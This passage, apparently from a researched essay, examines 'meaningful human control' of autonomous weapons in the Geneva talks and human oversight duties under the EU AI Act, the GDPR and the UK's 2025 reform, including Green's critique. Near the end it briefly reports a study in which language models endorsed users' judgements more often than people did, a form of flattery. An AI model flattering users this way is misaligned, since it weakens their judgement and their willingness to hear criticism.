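For weapons, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly asked who should exercise control, over what, when and how. An army can restrict the weapon, restrict where it operates, or give people ways to supervise it. It can often make up for weak supervision with tighter restrictions, such as allowing a weapon to fire only at incoming missiles over open sea.

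Critics often complain that the idea is too vague. The ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018) noted that states had no agreed definition, even though supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons both accepted that some human control was necessary. Without a shared definition, the two sides could easily agree on the term while meaning different things by it.

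The philosophical theory is more precise, but it does not specify its most important number, which is how reliably a system must track reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking can be imperfect and that someone has to set a reasonable threshold. If a weapon recognises 95% of ambulances and soldiers recognise 90%, one might count the weapon as tracking the relevant reasons. But then much of the argument about control again becomes a comparison of error rates, which many campaigners wanted to avoid.

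Others worry that the standard is too demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes its accuracy compared with other weapons, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all this under present conditions. They conclude that armies need better training and institutions, and that a weapon that started attacks unsupervised in a changing environment would not be under meaningful human control. Commanders have less to consider if the weapon has a narrow job, so the standard rules out some uses of autonomy much more firmly than others.

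### Control or judgement

The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to "meaningful human control". Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, considered "judgment" more passive than "control".

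The American government defended its wording in a working paper for the 2018 Geneva talks. It argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, if she reflexively pressed a button to approve whatever the weapon recommended. This is a good objection, and Horowitz and Scharre used almost the same example to explain why control has to be meaningful. But a person can also have judgement without control, as when an operator realises that a target is wrong too late to stop the weapon. A rule that covers both cases has to mention both control and judgement. "Appropriate" is also no more precise than "meaningful", and under the directive the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

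The directive may change. Citing the *Washington Post*, China's state news agency Xinhua reported that President Trump had signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days. It also reported that the government had published no new version by late September.

Other forums use different terms. Bode (2025) notes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that principles from the Geneva talks refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction", while the declaration from a separate series of summits on military AI calls for human oversight.

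### The Geneva talks

States negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting the elements of a possible agreement.

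The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but did not require a person to approve each attack. Under the draft, states would make sure that a human assessed the legal obligations, that the weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that people could deactivate it in time or it would deactivate itself. They would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would also train operators, make interfaces understandable and reduce automation bias. Most of these measures would help a weapon meet the tracking or tracing condition, although the draft did not use those terms.

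In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC went further and asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also proposed that autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can stop being military targets, as when a bus that carries troops in the morning carries only civilians in the afternoon.

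The final report, which the experts adopted in September 2026, was weaker than the draft. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it still affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with international law. But it dropped the references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), also citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the final text also dropped a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

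Governments then explained what they took the surviving words to mean. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the American delegate praising the report's paragraphs on "control and human judgment", so the United States no longer objects to "control" as long as "judgment" appears with it. Italy understood that people could exercise control and judgment either directly or indirectly. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the words don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

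Turkey's reading is consistent with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which doesn't require constant direct control either. The theory gives much less support to the deletions. If a person doesn't approve each attack, her control depends on the weapon behaving predictably and on someone being able to find out afterwards why it acted as it did. The report keeps restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, which may imply some predictability. But a state that relies on control in advance has more reason to specify what that control requires.

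In November 2026 the parties met at a review conference in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, according to JURIST. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter that favours a treaty, describes the last night of the talks. Under the draft on screen at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

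The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The ICRC regretted the outcome, while Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, under which the group was only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). But because the draft requires consensus, the governments that removed the detail in September can also veto its return.

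## Laws that require human oversight

The Geneva talks have not produced a binding rule on human control of weapons, but legislators have written human oversight into civilian law. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires people to oversee certain AI systems while they are in use, and its data protection regulation restricts important decisions that are fully automated.

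### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI in products that an outside body must check for safety, such as many medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and welfare benefits. The mammogram and welfare software in the earlier examples would normally be high-risk.

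The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main provision. Under it, the company that develops a high-risk system must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The table lists what the overseer must be able to do, with examples from a welfare office whose software recommends stopping people's benefits.

| The overseer must be able to | In the welfare office |
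|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | The official knows that the software has no record of recent illness |
| Stay aware that she may rely on it too much | She knows that people tend to approve whatever software recommends |
| Interpret its output correctly | She can tell whether a flag means suspected fraud or a missing form |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it at all | She can keep paying a family that the software flagged |
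| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | She can halt the whole batch if it suddenly flags thousands of families |

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The AI Act alone wouldn't prevent a hospital from letting software clear low-risk mammograms by itself if someone who understood the software's limits monitored the results and could stop it. The act therefore allows both AI that compensates for human limits and AI that supports human judgement.

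Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias, but only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. That is weak protection, since wrong AI advice has misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Automation bias also depends on how many cases a person has to handle, which the developer doesn't control.

The organisation that uses the system, which the act calls the deployer, does control it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using it as instructed could be dangerous. But Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An official with three minutes per family arguably lacks the necessary support,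 but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

Competent people with authority may still not check an AI's work. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### Two people for a biometric match

The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

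Suppose a station's cameras produce 100 false matches a day, and a reviewer wrongly confirms one in five. With one reviewer, 20 innocent people a day would face questioning. Requiring two reviewers to confirm each match would reduce that to four if their errors were unrelated, but the number would stay close to 20 if the same resemblances fooled both. Having them check separately would at least prevent one from following the other. With two reviewers, the station would also miss more real matches, because either could reject one.

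EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider the rule disproportionate. This exception is hard to justify on grounds of harm, because a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### When the rules apply

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

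A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same model. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 could go on selling that design, and its customers would not have to appoint an overseer. Some exemptions may not last, because software changes often, but companies will have a reason to argue that their updates are minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the welfare office could have nearly four more years.

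The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support such learning. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the regulation kept the stricter duty to appoint competent overseers.

The missing standards will be difficult to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is unclear when oversight counts as "effective", or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but would have to test the overseer on cases with known answers to find out whether she improves decisions. The welfare official could easily meet a standard that required only the button and a training certificate, and still approve every mistake.

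### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

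The GDPR sets further limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. If a hospital's software sent all-clear letters without a radiologist, and a court found that the letters affected women significantly enough for these limits to apply, the hospital would need each woman's explicit consent or a law that served a substantial public interest. A design that the AI Act allows could still break the GDPR.

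Because of the word "solely", a company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), limited this option in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

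In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision because lenders drew on it "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also worried about a loophole if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

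By the same logic, the welfare software's recommendations might count as decisions if the official approves nearly all of them. The argument would be less direct, because the judges relied partly on the fact that one company calculated the score and another used it. In the welfare office, the same organisation produces the recommendations and acts on them.

It is also hard to say what drawing strongly on a score means. Suppose a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the score, or they may be checking each file carefully and finding that nearly all of these applicants are bad risks. To tell the difference, the bank could give staff the same files with different scores and see how often their decisions change.

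If regulators looked only at how often staff agreed with the score, a bank would have an incentive to encourage its staff to override it more often. The bank could then escape Article 22 even if its staff were no better at overriding the score than most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports that a draft compromise among the member states left this change out. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the package is not yet law.

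### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most decisions that significantly affect people without human involvement, if they tell those people about the decision and let them give their side, contest it and obtain human intervention. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, so a British hospital wanting to automate its all-clear letters would face restrictions much like those in the EU.

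Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The idea is older than the law. In 2020, Britain's data protection regulator issued guidance that a decision could fall under Article 22 even if a person had "rubber-stamped" it, as Ben Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

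The reform gives companies less reason to hire a token reviewer, because most of them no longer need one to automate decisions lawfully. Some still have a reason, because the new safeguards don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. The reform also moves much of the human review from before the decision to after it, when it helps only people who appeal. Suppose software refuses 1,000 loan applications, 100 of them wrongly. If a fifth of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and a reviewer corrects three-quarters of those cases, she fixes 15 errors, and the other 85 people still don't get their loans.

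Checking every refusal in advance might not work better than hearing appeals. A reviewer who corrected 40% of the 100 wrong refusals would fix 40 errors, but if she also reversed 5% of the 900 correct refusals, she would approve 45 bad loans. In an appeal, the applicant can supply facts that were not in the file, for example that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, which gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the software.

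### Green's critique

Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm at their discretion. A third group requires human involvement to be meaningful, typically by expecting officials to understand the algorithm, have the power to override it and avoid relying on it too much.

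All three assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. An agency can avoid a rule about solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion does little good if officials override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Requiring officials to understand the algorithm and resist automation bias is difficult too, because explanations and warnings have often failed to help people do so in experiments.

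His other objection is that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Officials and the public feel safe because a person is checking, and both the agency and the company that sold the software can blame that person when something goes wrong. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that a judge could consider a risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, partly because the judge was free to disagree with it. But the company that made the software kept its weighting of the factors secret from both Loomis and the judge, so it is unclear how the judge would have known when to disagree.

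Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval. The AI Act goes part of the way. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it and describe how people will oversee it, but the assessment doesn't have to include evidence that the oversight works.

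This proposal puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, and the welfare office would probably fail the test. Its weakness is that it requires evidence about the new system but none about the old one. The Miami court whose judges differed so widely on Colombian asylum claims never had to prove that it treated similar cases alike. An agency should have to compare the software, under its planned oversight, with the agency's current way of making decisions, because otherwise a strict approval process could keep a worse practice in place.

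Lawmakers have mostly not taken Green's advice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

### Someone able to refuse

A defender of these laws can reply that Green puts too much weight on how many errors the overseer catches. A legal duty also gives someone the authority to say no. If the welfare software flagged every family in one district, an official with the legal power to override it could refuse to stop their payments, and her manager could not easily treat that as disobedience. If the office ignored her, a court could ask whom it had appointed, what training she had and why nobody listened. This is a narrower version of the argument that a state needs officials who can resist.

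The reply is strongest for blatant errors and abusive orders, which an official can recognise without much skill at judging the software. It is weak for a subtle mistake in a single family's file. A right to refuse is also little use to an official if exercising it damages her career. McClune complains that systems penalise the person whom the AI Act requires to be able to override them. The act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but an official who overrides the software more often than her colleagues hasn't reported anything, so her employer could still mark her down as slow.

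Green's proposal and this reply are compatible. The law could require an agency to prove that its oversight works and also to appoint someone who is allowed to refuse. The proof could include a record of what happened to officials who refused.

### The people around the system

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that lawmakers and researchers focus too much on one overseer and one machine. She draws on the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, who argue that expertise exists in relationships between people rather than simply in the individual professional. If so, the quality of oversight depends on how a system's users deal with each other, its developers and the people it affects.

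AI can weaken these relationships. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan might once have asked a colleague, but a precise-looking risk score may make that seem unnecessary. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so. She fears that professionals who get used to such agreement will become less willing to hear criticism. This concern is plausible for chatbots but applies less to risk scores, which don't flatter users. Her account is theoretical, and she doesn't test whether teams with better relationships catch more errors.

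The law deals poorly with the isolation of human overseers. An employer could give every overseer the training and authority that Article 26 requires and still leave each of them to work alone. The university tutors who contradicted each other about an AI learning assistant needed an agreed standard more than extra training. Banks wants professionals to work with developers on the system's data and monitoring, so that they can use what they learn from its mistakes to change it.

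More contact between reviewers could also make their errors more alike, which is why the AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches separately. A hospital could get the benefits of both contact and separate checks by having two radiologists record their own readings first, then discuss the scans they disagree on and report the software's mistakes to its developer.
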